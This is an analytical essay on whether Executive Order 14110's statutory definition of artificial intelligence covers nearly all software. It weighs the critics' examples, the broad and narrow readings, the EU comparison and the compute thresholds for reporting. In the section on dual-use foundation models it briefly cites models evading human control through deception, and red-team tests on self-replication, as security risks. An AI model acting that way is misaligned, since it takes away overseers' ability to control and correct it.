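# Did Executive Order 14110 Define Nearly All Software as Artificial Intelligence?

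## The order, its borrowed definition and the objection

Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was President Joe Biden's main instrument of AI policy. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. It ran to almost 20,000 words and assigned work to dozens of federal agencies on subjects from biological weapons to housing discrimination. Its drafters took their definition of artificial intelligence from a law that Congress had passed almost three years earlier. Within days, critics objected that the definition also covered ordinary software, such as a stock spreadsheet from 1981 or the controls of an automatic toilet. The objection mixes the question of which programs the wording could cover with the question of what legal effect that had on a program or the company that sold it.

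### What the order could do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It has force only where the Constitution or an Act of Congress gives the president the power to issue it. Courts can strike down an order that goes further, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 after Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills. A later president can cancel an order by signing a new one.

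The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directly binds only the heads of agencies, and Section 3(a) leaves out the independent regulatory agencies. One of these is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator, so Biden could only encourage it to consider using its powers.

The order affected private companies mostly indirectly. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *White House Issues Sweeping AI Executive Order*, told employers that the order created no new law for the private sector and instead pushed agencies to act. That was nearly right, but in a few places Biden used existing statutes to reach companies. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial supply, for reports from developers of the largest models, and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for rules on cloud computing sold to foreign customers.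 His message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, records that he authorised the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations and to use all the powers granted by the second Act.

The order's eight guiding principles covered safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Most of the rest assigned work to officials. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC and an opponent of the order, counted 136 deliverables in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. Companies did not need a licence to build or sell AI, and Axios (2023) described Biden's approach as "more carrot than stick".

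### The text and where it came from

Section 3(b) gives AI the meaning in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), a paragraph of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and copies out that paragraph. The first sentence, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, defines AI as a "machine-based system" that "can" produce "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of a "given set of human-defined objectives". The second describes three steps that such systems carry out with inputs from machines and people. They perceive their surroundings, whether real or virtual, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and draw inferences from the models to work out what to report or do.

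The definition can be read in two ways, depending on how its two sentences fit together. Only the first sentence uses the word "means", so a reader can take it as the whole test and the second as a description of what AI systems typically do (the broad reading). On the narrow reading, a system must also perceive, build a model automatically and draw inferences from it. In support of the narrow reading, Congress joined these steps with "and" and presumably meant them to have some effect. Nothing else in the Act's list of definitions settles the point. Congress defined machine learning separately, as an "application of artificial intelligence" in which systems learn from data without explicit programming, so it evidently thought of AI as the larger category.

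Biden's drafters then added a broader term of their own, "AI system", which section 3(e) defines as any software, hardware, tool or similar item that operates "in whole or in part using AI". A large program with one small AI component is therefore an AI system, even if the rest of it is ordinary software.

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI. Congress repeated its definition almost word for word as the first sentence of the statute's definition, but left out the OECD's statement that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. The steps in the second sentence come from a longer description by an OECD expert group, published the same year, in which the models could come from automated analysis or be built manually by people. Congress kept only the automated route.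 This small cut matters a good deal on the narrow reading, because a program that only follows rules a person wrote by hand no longer has the kind of model the definition requires.

Congress wrote the definition for the 2020 Act, which coordinated and funded federal work on AI and became law on 1 January 2021 as a division of the annual defence bill. The Act provided for an initiative office, an interagency committee, an advisory committee, a task force on shared research resources and a set of research institutes, along with programmes at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Its list of definitions begins "In this chapter", so Congress defined AI for those purposes only. If the definition was too broad, the likely result was that some research money went to projects that were only arguably AI.

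Lawmakers often copy definitions from one law into another. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook of legal definitions, traces nearly every definition of AI in existing or proposed law to one of four families, which lawmakers adapt for new uses. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues, 2024), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, uses the same definition as Executive Order 14110 in its proposals to the White House. Trump's AI order of January 2025, which CounselStack reprints, uses it too, so the definition remained in use after Executive Order 14110 ended.

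### The critics

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, raised the objection two days after the signing. In *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023), on his newsletter Hardcore Software, he quoted the definition in full and said it also applied to a typical financial spreadsheet that turns stock quotes into advice to buy or sell. He was thinking of a spreadsheet on the original PC of 1981, with 256K of memory, a monochrome screen and a 300-baud modem connected to a Dow Jones information service. Hardly anyone would call a spreadsheet on such an old machine artificial intelligence, so a definition that includes it is far from ordinary usage.

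Sinofsky also objected to the procedure. He argued that when Congress drafts a statute, its debates over definitions leave a public record, whereas section 3 of the order presents its definition as settled, with no way to challenge it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the definition comes from earlier legislation, though that was written for another purpose, and firms can challenge in court the regulations that agencies issue under an order.

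Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about extinction risk from advanced AI, wanted the government to act. In *On the Executive Order* (2023), he judged the order a mostly competent document that chiefly demanded reports, but with one "big mistake", its definition of AI. He asked whether the definition would apply to "an existing automated toilet flusher" and left the question open. He complained that it covered many computer systems for which the order's measures served no purpose, which makes it what lawyers call over-inclusive.

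He also thought the definition was under-inclusive, meaning it might miss systems the order was plainly meant to cover. The phrase "human-defined objectives" could exclude a system that generates its own objectives, and he wondered whether DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, counted as AI at all. He gave no reason for his doubt about DALL-E, but the most likely one is that a picture is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, the outputs the definition lists. The OECD addressed both points in its own definition on 8 November 2023, nine days after the order, by allowing for implicit objectives and adding content to the list of outputs, but Biden's order kept the older wording.

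Mowshowitz also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write a replacement definition, which he rated above the official text. GPT-4's version shows how hard it is to write a definition that excludes ordinary software. It listed five capabilities, any one of which would make a system AI, and one of them was forecasting from input data, so the list alone would cover a great deal of simple software. A closing exclusion narrowed the definition by ruling out systems that rely solely on "preprogrammed heuristics, simple statistical methods, or traditional databases". Neither Congress nor the White House wrote such an exclusion.

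Chilson took the objection to Congress in March 2024. By then head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, he told a House subcommittee in written testimony that the order "defines AI to include a wide swath of software". He credited Sinofsky with the point about 1980s financial software and added his own examples, including social media feeds and content moderation, targeted advertising, search engines, in-game bots and insurance models.

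That list is uneven evidence that the definition is too broad. The old spreadsheet supports Chilson's case better than the search engine does, because feeds, advertising and search had run on machine learning for years. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, testified beside Chilson as a fellow critic of the order, and she named better search results as an example of AI that people had long used without realising it. A definition that covers search is therefore not obviously too broad.

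Sinofsky and Chilson both granted that the definition did little harm in the 2020 Act, where Congress had put it. Sinofsky called the Act a spending bill meant to foster AI, and he found the wording fine for handing out money, if broad and potentially wasteful. Chilson explained that the vague and over-inclusive definition had drawn little attention there because software developers could ignore the Act without legal consequence. Both argued that Biden's order was different because its stated aim was "governing the development and use of AI". Dozens of agencies would be writing guidance and regulations based on the same definition, so companies would no longer have what Chilson called "the luxury of ignorance".

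Sinofsky and Chilson are right that the harm a loose definition does depends on how it is used, but their argument has to be tested against each provision of the order, and it may then prove less than they wanted. Where Biden used the word AI to set up more research institutes or to attract skilled immigrants, the loose wording was about as harmless as it had been in 2020. Where he imposed a requirement but used a narrower term to set its scope, the breadth of "AI" made little difference to who had to comply. The harm they feared could come only from an operative duty, a provision that requires a company or an agency to do something, whose scope depends on the borrowed definition itself.

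### The House hearing

*White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's transcript of the hearing at which Chilson and Huddleston testified, contains little about the definition. The members who attended on 21 March 2024 mainly discussed whether the Defense Production Act could support the reporting requirements for AI developers. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, called the order broad in her opening statement, but she meant the number of agencies it involved.

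Chilson raised the definition himself, as the second of two ways in which the order overreached, and put it more plainly than he had in writing. He told the members it was so broad that "it covers common everyday software". When Mace asked the panel how the order might stifle innovation, he answered that, as he and some other experts read it, the definition could include "formulas in complicated spreadsheets", and that software development generally might then be regulated.

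Only Huddleston took up the point. She worried about definitions that could reach far into "everyday algorithms", and gave the example of someone who uses an AI editing tool to remove an object from the background of a picture, which then gets labelled as AI-generated. That is a fair worry about labelling rules, but it doesn't show that the definition is too wide, since an AI editing tool is AI on anybody's account. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked the order at the same table but didn't mention the definition in his opening statement. The institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, a critique from the day of the signing, doesn't mention it either, though it discusses the Defense Production Act, the FTC and federal procurement at length.

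No member asked about the definition. Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat, answered Chilson's complaints that the order was too long, usurped Congress and overreached, but not his complaint about the definition. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, had the best chance to reply, because Mace turned to her right after the remark about spreadsheets. She answered that the order would give companies certainty and a baseline, and that much of it concerned the workforce, research and consumer protection. Earlier, when asked about criminal penalties, she had pointed out that the Defense Production Act applied to "only specific aspects" of the order. That point could have led to a reply that the order's broadest wording and strictest duties were in different parts of the text, but nobody made that argument. The subject got so little time that the lack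 of a reply is weak evidence of agreement, but it left Chilson's reading untested in the record.

### Nearly all software, or a wide swath of it

The claim that the order defined nearly all software as AI is a loose paraphrase that goes beyond what these critics wrote. Sinofsky named one kind of spreadsheet, Mowshowitz asked about one kind of bathroom fitting, and Chilson's "wide swath" means a large share, but far from all. Nobody at the hearing used the stronger wording either.

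Sinofsky wrote that "everything that exists already fits within these definitions", but he was writing about dual-use foundation models, not software in general. The order uses that term for very large, general models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose serious security risks. Sinofsky argued that existing language models, and the internet before them, already posed the dangers the order listed.

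The business writer Josh Bernoff took the objection furthest, on the same day as Sinofsky. In *Newsletter 1 November 2023* he quoted the definition and asked which of seven things was not AI: ChatGPT, Facebook, Amazon, the programming language C++, a person at a keyboard in front of a stock-trading application, an aircraft engine and the power grid. His rhetorical question implied that all seven were, which would mean the definition covered nearly all software and much else. But he did not check any of them against the wording. One reader commented that the definition did seem to include anything at or above the level of an algorithm, and that this was sensible.

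Some people who did not fear regulation also read the definition broadly. Strether (2023), in *Biden’s Weak and Patchy Executive Order “Regulating” AI*, quotes the accounting and consulting firm EY as saying that the order affected "any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions". Strether concluded that the order could, at least in theory, cover a washing machine that works out its own spin cycle, but Strether's main complaint was that the order was too weak. A summary on the legal site Lawfare gives only the first sentence of the definition, and Scientific American took "artificial intelligence" in the order to mean "automated predictive, perceptive or generative software". These examples suggest that the broad reading came naturally to professional readers, but they are poor evidence that it is correct, because EY and Lawfare stopped at the first sentence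 and did not say what the second one does.

There is a strong claim, that nearly every program meets the definition, and a moderate one, that the definition covers much software few people would call AI. The critics' examples, which are old or trivial, support the moderate claim if they hold up. Even if a toilet flusher counts as AI, more sophisticated software need not, because the definition sorts systems by what they do and, on the narrow reading, by how they do it, and contains no test of how advanced they are. A simple device that makes a decision could meet the definition while a far more complex program that makes none does not. Establishing the strong claim would require going through what ordinary programs do, whereas the moderate claim needs only a few common kinds of software that meet the definition and that nobody thinks of as AI.

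## Which programs the wording covers

On either reading, a program counts as AI only if it satisfies the first sentence of the statutory definition. Most of the requirements in that sentence exclude very few programs.

### The first sentence

A "machine-based system" can be hardware, software or both, so any program running on a computer qualifies. In *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) contrasted the phrase with the European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act, which covered only software.

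"Human-defined objectives" is nearly as easy to satisfy, because people write ordinary programs for a purpose. If the phrase excludes anything, it is more likely to exclude an advanced system than an ordinary program. Christine Custis points out in Aspen Digital's handbook that people may not always define the objectives of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a blog post on its definition, answers this well by arguing that one can always trace a system's objectives back to the person who started its development, even where the system works out sub-goals for itself.

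The requirement of "influencing real or virtual environments" is loose too. *The technical landscape*, a 2019 OECD chapter on its expert group's description of AI, includes environments that are physical, social or mental, as well as virtual ones like a board game. It also allows a person to be the part of the system that acts on the environment. A spreadsheet that leads its owner to sell some shares therefore influences a real environment.

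The remaining phrase, "predictions, recommendations or decisions", mostly determines which programs qualify. A file copier produces a duplicate, and a plain text editor stores and displays what someone types. Neither output is a prediction or a recommendation, and it is a decision only if that word includes very small choices inside a program. A weather program makes predictions, Sinofsky's stock spreadsheet makes recommendations, and the toilet flusher decides when to flush. The definition doesn't require a program to do this well or by any particular method, so one that recommended shares at random would also qualify.

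The word "can" broadens the definition further, because a system need only be capable of such outputs. When a spreadsheet makes recommendations, it makes more sense to treat the program and its formulas together as the system than to treat the program alone as one, since there is no "given set" of objectives until somebody writes the formulas. If an empty spreadsheet program counted as AI because its user could write formulas that make recommendations, every programmable computer would count too.

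### The second sentence

On the broad reading the test ends there, while the narrow reading adds the three steps. Like the placing of "means", the general plural in the second sentence, "Artificial intelligence systems use", also favours the broad reading. People use such plurals to describe a class without setting a test for each member. For example, "Birds build nests" is a fair description of birds, even though many cuckoos build no nests and are still birds.

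The narrow reading depends heavily on the word "and", which Congress also used when it wrote that AI systems use "machine and human-based inputs" to perceive "real and virtual environments". If every "and" sets a strict requirement, a system that perceives only a virtual environment is not AI. That would exclude AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's champion Go program, which perceives only a simulated board. The OECD's experts used AlphaGo Zero as an example, and they had written "and/or" in both places. A supporter of the narrow reading therefore has to take the "and" between the three steps strictly and the other two loosely.

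The main argument against the broad reading is that it leaves the second sentence with no effect, which courts try to avoid. The three steps are also the only part of the definition that describes how a system works, and without them little separates AI from any other automation. Congress is also unlikely to have meant its national AI initiative to cover bathroom fittings.

But the narrow reading is awkward too, because a strict requirement of automatic model-building would exclude many expert systems. These systems apply rules that specialists wrote by hand, and they have been part of AI research for decades. The narrow reading would also limit AI almost entirely to machine learning, which Congress treated as only one application of AI. The grammar somewhat favours the broad reading and the purpose of the Act favours the narrow one, so a court could reasonably choose either.

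### The missing word "manually"

The drafting history slightly supports the narrow reading, because the OECD's expert group had allowed models to be built manually and Congress dropped that option. The group's wording, which Floridi quotes, was "in an automated manner (e.g. with ML, or manually)", where ML means machine learning. He labels the passage the OECD's AI principles of 2018, which is misleading because the recommendation the OECD adopted in May 2019 contains neither the three steps nor the word "manually".

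Congress may have made the cut to exclude models that people build by hand, or to tidy the wording. The text in brackets was muddled because it gave "manually" as an example of an automated manner. A summary of the same work, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, puts the whole phrase in brackets, which makes automatic and manual building look like alternatives.

The drafters also cut the expert group's phrase "It does so by", which introduced the steps and tied them to the outputs in the previous sentence. Without those words, the steps look more like a description of AI systems in general, so this cut supports the opposite reading from the first. Together, the two cuts are weak evidence for either side.

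### An agency that made the steps a test

The Treasury Department adopted a definition very close to the narrow reading in a November 2024 rule that restricts American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. The *AI system* entry in the Code of Federal Regulations repeats the first sentence of the statutory definition almost word for word, then adds "i.e., a system that" before the three steps, which turns them into conditions. Treasury also changed the second step to require that the model come from "automated or algorithmic statistical analysis".

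The rule does not interpret 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), because Treasury wrote it under Executive Order 14105, not 14110. Its "i.e." can also support either side. Treasury's lawyers may have added it because they thought the steps spelled out what the first sentence already meant, or because the older wording did not make the steps a test. The rule does show that an agency imposing prohibitions on investors wanted a test of how a system works, and that it could create one by adding a few words.

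Even a direct agency reading of the statute would not settle the matter, because the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies on unclear statutes in *Loper Bright* (2024). Nicholas Garcia argues in the introduction to the Aspen Digital handbook that the ruling puts more pressure on lawmakers to get their definitions right.

### Seven programs

The two readings give different answers for three of seven test programs, and two of those three depend on further details.

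| Program | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| File copier | No, unless every branch in the code is a decision | No |
| Plain text editor | No, with the same exception | No |
| Toilet flusher | Yes | No |
| Stock spreadsheet | Yes | Only if it derives its rule from data |
| Physics-based weather forecast | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "model" |
| Trained credit score | Yes | Yes |
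| Chatbot | Yes | Yes |

The flusher perceives something through its sensor and opens a valve in response, but it fails the narrow reading at the second step. Its signal that someone has walked away is a sensor reading, which counts as a model abstracted through analysis only if those words are read very loosely.

Sinofsky's spreadsheet is a harder case. If its owner types in a rule to sell whenever a share falls 10 per cent below its average price, the machine collects quotes and applies a rule that a person supplied, so the spreadsheet is not AI on the narrow reading. If the owner instead writes formulas that fit a line to past prices and extend it to next week, the machine derives a small model from data. *The technical landscape* counts linear regression, the standard way of fitting such a line, as a machine learning technique, and adds that economists have used such techniques for decades.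 A PC from 1981 could run these formulas, so it could run AI on the narrow reading.

The weather forecast example comes from Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who wrote another chapter of the Aspen Digital handbook. A traditional forecasting program takes measurements of temperature, pressure and wind and uses the equations of physics to produce predictions, which lead people to wear coats and farmers to delay planting. Mitchell objected that the OECD's revised definition of 2023 covered such programs, though people do not generally consider them AI. Her example meets the first sentence of the American definition just as easily.

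Whether the forecast also passes the narrow reading depends on what a model is. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and found two senses of the word. The older sense is a representation of part of the world, and the newer is a component that results from building or training, such as the trained network inside a chatbot. A forecasting program automatically turns its measurements into a picture of the atmosphere, which is a model in the older sense. It has no trained component, because people wrote its equations. The OECD's experts used the older sense in 2019, and Congress took the steps from them, so the forecast has a good claim to be AI even on the narrow reading.

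A credit-scoring system clearly meets the definition, and the OECD's chapter uses one as a worked example. The system receives records of who repaid their loans, along with some rules from people. It abstracts these into a statistical model and uses the model to produce a score that affects whether an applicant gets a loan. Lenders were using statistical scores long before most of their customers had heard of machine learning. The moderate claim, that the definition covers much software few people would call AI, therefore does not depend entirely on the broad reading, though the more striking examples do.

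Whether this makes the definition over-inclusive depends on its purpose. In *What is AI?*, the OECD describes its revised definition as inclusive, covering systems from simple to complex. It says there is no clear line between AI and other software, and gives the example of programs that read printed text, which people once widely regarded as AI but now mostly do not. The OECD treats the definition as a starting point, and says governments may need further criteria when they apply it in a specific context.

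### How the EU treats simple software

European lawmakers had the same difficulty. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act listed techniques including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches, and Floridi thought the list covered essentially everything. He worried that makers of fridges and washing machines would avoid adding smart features to their products to avoid compliance costs. The final Act of 2024 has a definition much closer to the OECD's revised one, under which an AI system "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs.

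The Commission published guidelines on that definition in February 2025. They exclude basic data processing, such as standard spreadsheet software without AI features, and some very simple forecasts, such as one that just repeats a past average. They include expert systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded. The European definition therefore matches neither American reading, because the broad one covers standard spreadsheet software and the narrow one leaves it doubtful whether many expert systems are covered. The guidelines have no force in American law and do not bind European courts. They are useful mainly as evidence that a regulator can start from similar wording and still explicitly exclude a plain spreadsheet.

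### Two routes to nearly all software

The strong claim, that nearly every program meets the definition, depends mainly on whether the file copier and the text editor meet it. There are two ways to argue that they do.

On one reading, every branch in a program counts as a decision. Programmers already use the word this way when they call a fork in a flowchart a decision. A file copier checks whether a file of the same name already exists and then overwrites it or stops. A text editor checks whether a line is full. Almost every program has branches like these, so on this reading almost every program would be AI.

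The other words in the list weigh against counting every branch as a decision. Courts usually read a word in a list in light of its neighbours, and predictions and recommendations are results that somebody can use or act on. A decision in that list is more naturally an outcome, such as refusing a loan or applying a car's brakes, than a step towards one. If every branch counted, the words "predictions" and "recommendations" would be almost unnecessary, because any program that predicts or recommends contains branches. The argument also needs the broad reading, since a file copier builds no model of anything. The line is still not sharp. A backup program that chooses which old files to delete is closer to the flusher than to the copier, but reasonable people could disagree.

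A program can also be covered as an "AI system", the order's term for software with at least one AI component. Sun and colleagues call this approach "all-encompassing". A word processor with a trained grammar checker is an AI system on either reading, and so is an email program with a trained spam filter. On the broad reading, the component need not be trained, so a spelling checker that suggests corrections from a fixed dictionary would be enough. Most large commercial programs probably qualify on that reading, because they have so many functions that at least one is likely to predict or recommend something.

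This is the closest the wording comes to the strong claim, and it comes closer as companies add AI to existing products. Treasury's investment rule has a similar clause. According to a legal commentary on LexBlog, businesses argued for narrowing the rule's definition because companies build AI features into existing systems. Treasury made only minor edits to the definition and stressed that the rule would reach only those who develop such systems. When Treasury described the rule as narrowly scoped, it was referring to the limited set of investments covered.

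Even so, a program with no AI component is not an AI system. This excludes plain text editors and the many small programs that convert files between formats or add up columns of figures. A court would have good reason to reject the argument that these programs count because of the hardware they run on. Modern processors contain a branch predictor, a circuit that predicts from past behaviour which branch of the code a program will take next, so in that sense all software on them runs partly on predictions. But counting every program as AI for that reason would make the definition useless. The strong claim therefore fails on any sensible reading of the words, though it is not far wrong for large commercial applications.

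### The opposite complaint

Floridi thought the definition was too narrow. He noted that the Commission's draft and an international technical standard both list "content" first among the outputs of AI, while the order's definition omits it. He argued that, read strictly, the order covers only systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and that "a lot of generative AI" does none of these. If he was right, the definition left out much of the field that had done most to put AI on the political agenda.

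He suggested that the gap came from the 2020 Act's background in defence and security, where content matters less. That explanation is doubtful, because Congress took the three outputs from the OECD, a civilian body. The wording also predates ChatGPT by more than three years.

Nathan Walker, who wrote the Aspen Digital handbook's chapter on the 2020 Act, replies that generative systems are based on predictive modelling, and that perceiving, abstracting and inferring describe how such models learn. A chatbot, for instance, writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The OECD took a similar view when it added "content" in 2023, explaining that content is technically a subset of predictions, recommendations or decisions and that the new word was a clarification.

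The reply succeeds for chatbots. A simpler argument is that a chatbot can recommend a laptop or predict an election if asked, and the definition requires only that a system can do such things. Image generators are a harder case because they give the user a picture, even though programs such as DALL-E 2 produce it by starting from random noise and repeatedly predicting what to remove. Walker concedes that the missing word "generate" leaves room for misinterpretation, and he recommends that Congress add it.

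Another part of section 3 closes most of this gap. It defines generative AI as "the class of AI models" that imitate their input data to produce synthetic content, such as images, video, audio and text, and it defines an AI model as a component that "implements AI technology". The drafters plainly regarded image generators as AI, so it would be perverse to use the general definition to exclude them. Mowshowitz, who had doubted whether DALL-E was covered, quoted the generative AI definition later in the same post and thought it seemed good in practice.

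That answer works only for Biden's order. Walker counts six executive orders by Biden and Trump that use the statutory definition, and says Biden's was the only order on AI to define generative AI as well. Under the others, an image generator counts as AI only if the prediction inside it is enough to meet the statutory definition.

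## What companies had to do, and which definitions decided it

Section 4.2 contained the order's most direct demands on private companies, so a loose definition of AI could have done the most harm there. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters, and to propose rules for cloud providers with foreign customers. Nearly all of these duties had a numerical threshold.

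### Who had to report, and what

Companies had to submit the model reports if they were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. They had to describe their current and planned training and say who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output). They also had to explain how they protected the training process and the weights from attack.

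The same companies had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Chilson quotes a letter from twenty state attorneys general saying that companies would have "to conduct various tests based on federal regulations". That overstates what the order required before federal guidance on testing came out. During that period, companies had to hand over the results of any tests "that the company has conducted" on subjects such as biological weapons and self-replication. The wording is less clear for the period after the guidance, but section 4.2 contains no separate instruction to run a test.

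Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, regardless of what it was used for.

The cloud duties concerned "Infrastructure as a Service", meaning rented computing power on which customers run their own software. American providers would have to report any foreign customer who used it to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. They would also have to cut off foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information, and require foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities.

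The White House text set interim limits, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own.

| Duty | Interim limit |
|---|---|
| Report on a model | Training used more than 10^26 operations |
| Report on a model trained mainly on biological sequence data | Training used more than 10^23 operations |
| Report on a computing cluster | Machines in one data centre, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI |
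| Report on a foreign cloud customer's training run | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the kind described above |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | None |

A cluster at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model limit of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are slower, but the cluster could plausibly train a reportable model within weeks.

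### How the terms nest

Under the order, a dual-use foundation model must be an "AI model", meaning a part of an information system that "implements AI technology" and uses computation, statistics or machine learning to turn inputs into outputs. "AI" in "AI technology" has the borrowed statutory meaning. A program outside the statutory definition therefore cannot be a dual-use foundation model, and the duty does not apply to it.

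The other conditions narrow the definition. The model must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It must generally use self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data from other parts, without human labels. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

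A broader definition of "AI" brings a program under the duty only if the program also meets all these conditions. Even if AI meant every program, an automatic toilet flusher would still fall outside the duty, because it has no training data and is used in only one context.

The interim limit applies to "any model" trained with enough computing power and does not repeat the main definition's other conditions. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, treats it in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* as a second, placeholder definition of a dual-use foundation model. For general-purpose models, the institute calls the threshold "both necessary and sufficient" for reporting. The separate limit for biological models supports this view, since a model trained mainly on genetic sequences may well lack the "broad data" that the main definition requires. If the institute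 is right, a developer needed only to count operations, and that number almost entirely determined which models had to be reported.

The cluster duty depends even less on how the order defines AI. The term appears in that duty only in the phrase "for training AI", which describes what the hardware could do, and the speed threshold excludes ordinary computers however AI is defined. The resellers' identity checks don't depend on AI. A foreign customer renting a server to host a text editor would face the same check as one renting it to train a chatbot.

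### A spreadsheet and the threshold

If Sinofsky's stock spreadsheet counted as AI and performed 10,000 calculations a second nonstop for ten years, it would perform about 3 × 10^12 operations. The threshold of 10^26 is about 30 trillion times higher, and the lower threshold for biological models is about 30 billion times higher.

This calculation assumes, in the critics' favour, that everything the spreadsheet does counts as training. The order's broad definition of an operation also helps their case, since it includes any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving numbers. Chilson noticed that the drafters seemed to have taken their definition of a floating-point operation from Wikipedia instead of the industry standard. That was careless, but no plausible way of counting operations would close a gap this large.

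Modern software on a single machine does not come close to the limit either. A computer performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to reach 10^26. A billion such computers running at full speed would reach it in little more than a day, but the limit counts only operations used to train a model, so spreadsheet recalculations on all those machines would not count toward it.

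### The survey and the reporting rule

The Commerce Department obtained reports. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as examples of companies that would have to disclose information.

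In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to replace this single survey with quarterly reporting. A company would notify the bureau of any activity over the limits in the past quarter or planned for the next six months, and then have 30 days to answer detailed questions. After reporting once, it would have to file for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

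The rule defines AI by reference to 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Sinofsky and Chilson had warned that agencies would carry the broad definition into regulations, and the bureau did so in this rule. The definition mattered a little more here than in the order's main text, because the trigger was "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the model met the other conditions for a dual-use foundation model. Those conditions mattered only in the bureau's follow-up questions.

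The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year, and noted that the order's threshold was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use". If the definition of AI had determined who had to report, the estimate would have been much higher than 15 companies, even if only the moderate claim about the definition's breadth is true.

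The rule also defined training as a process by which an AI model "learns from data using computing power". This excludes a traditional weather forecasting model, which arguably counts as AI but runs on equations that people wrote. Running it would not be training, however much computing power it used.

The bureau raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, and left biological models to a separate survey.

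The rule was still a draft when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The department's spring 2025 agenda still listed it among rules at the final stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). A 2026 summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg of a later agenda does not list the rule as pending, completed or withdrawn, but the summary covers only rules that affect international trade. The rule apparently never took effect. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, the federal government does not regulate the development of the most advanced models, while the European Union, California and New York do.

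### The cloud rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed its cloud rule on 29 January 2024. The preamble to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) traces the rule to two orders. The duty of American providers to verify their foreign customers came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021. Biden's order added the reports on AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers.

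This rule also adopted the statutory definition of AI, but its reporting duty was more loosely worded than the one for developers. It covered any AI model that had the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model, or other "technical parameters of concern", and could aid activities such as social engineering or disinformation. The scope of the duty depended mainly on binding technical conditions that the bureau planned to publish, which might include a minimum amount of computing power. A model would count if it met them. Without those conditions, the wording could cover quite modest software.

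The rule's broadest definition was of a cloud service. The bureau called it "expansive" and said it included content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution. In section 4.2, this definition covered more ordinary technology than the definition of AI did.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) provides for civil fines of up to $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Providers would have had 15 days to report a covered training run, including the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations and the expected dates.

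Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks, but in their comment on the rule they urged the bureau not to monitor AI training until allied countries had agreed to matching rules. A March 2025 copy of AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, still listed the cloud rule as proposed and not enacted. Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction to collect training reports, but the 2021 order remained a basis for checking customers' identities.

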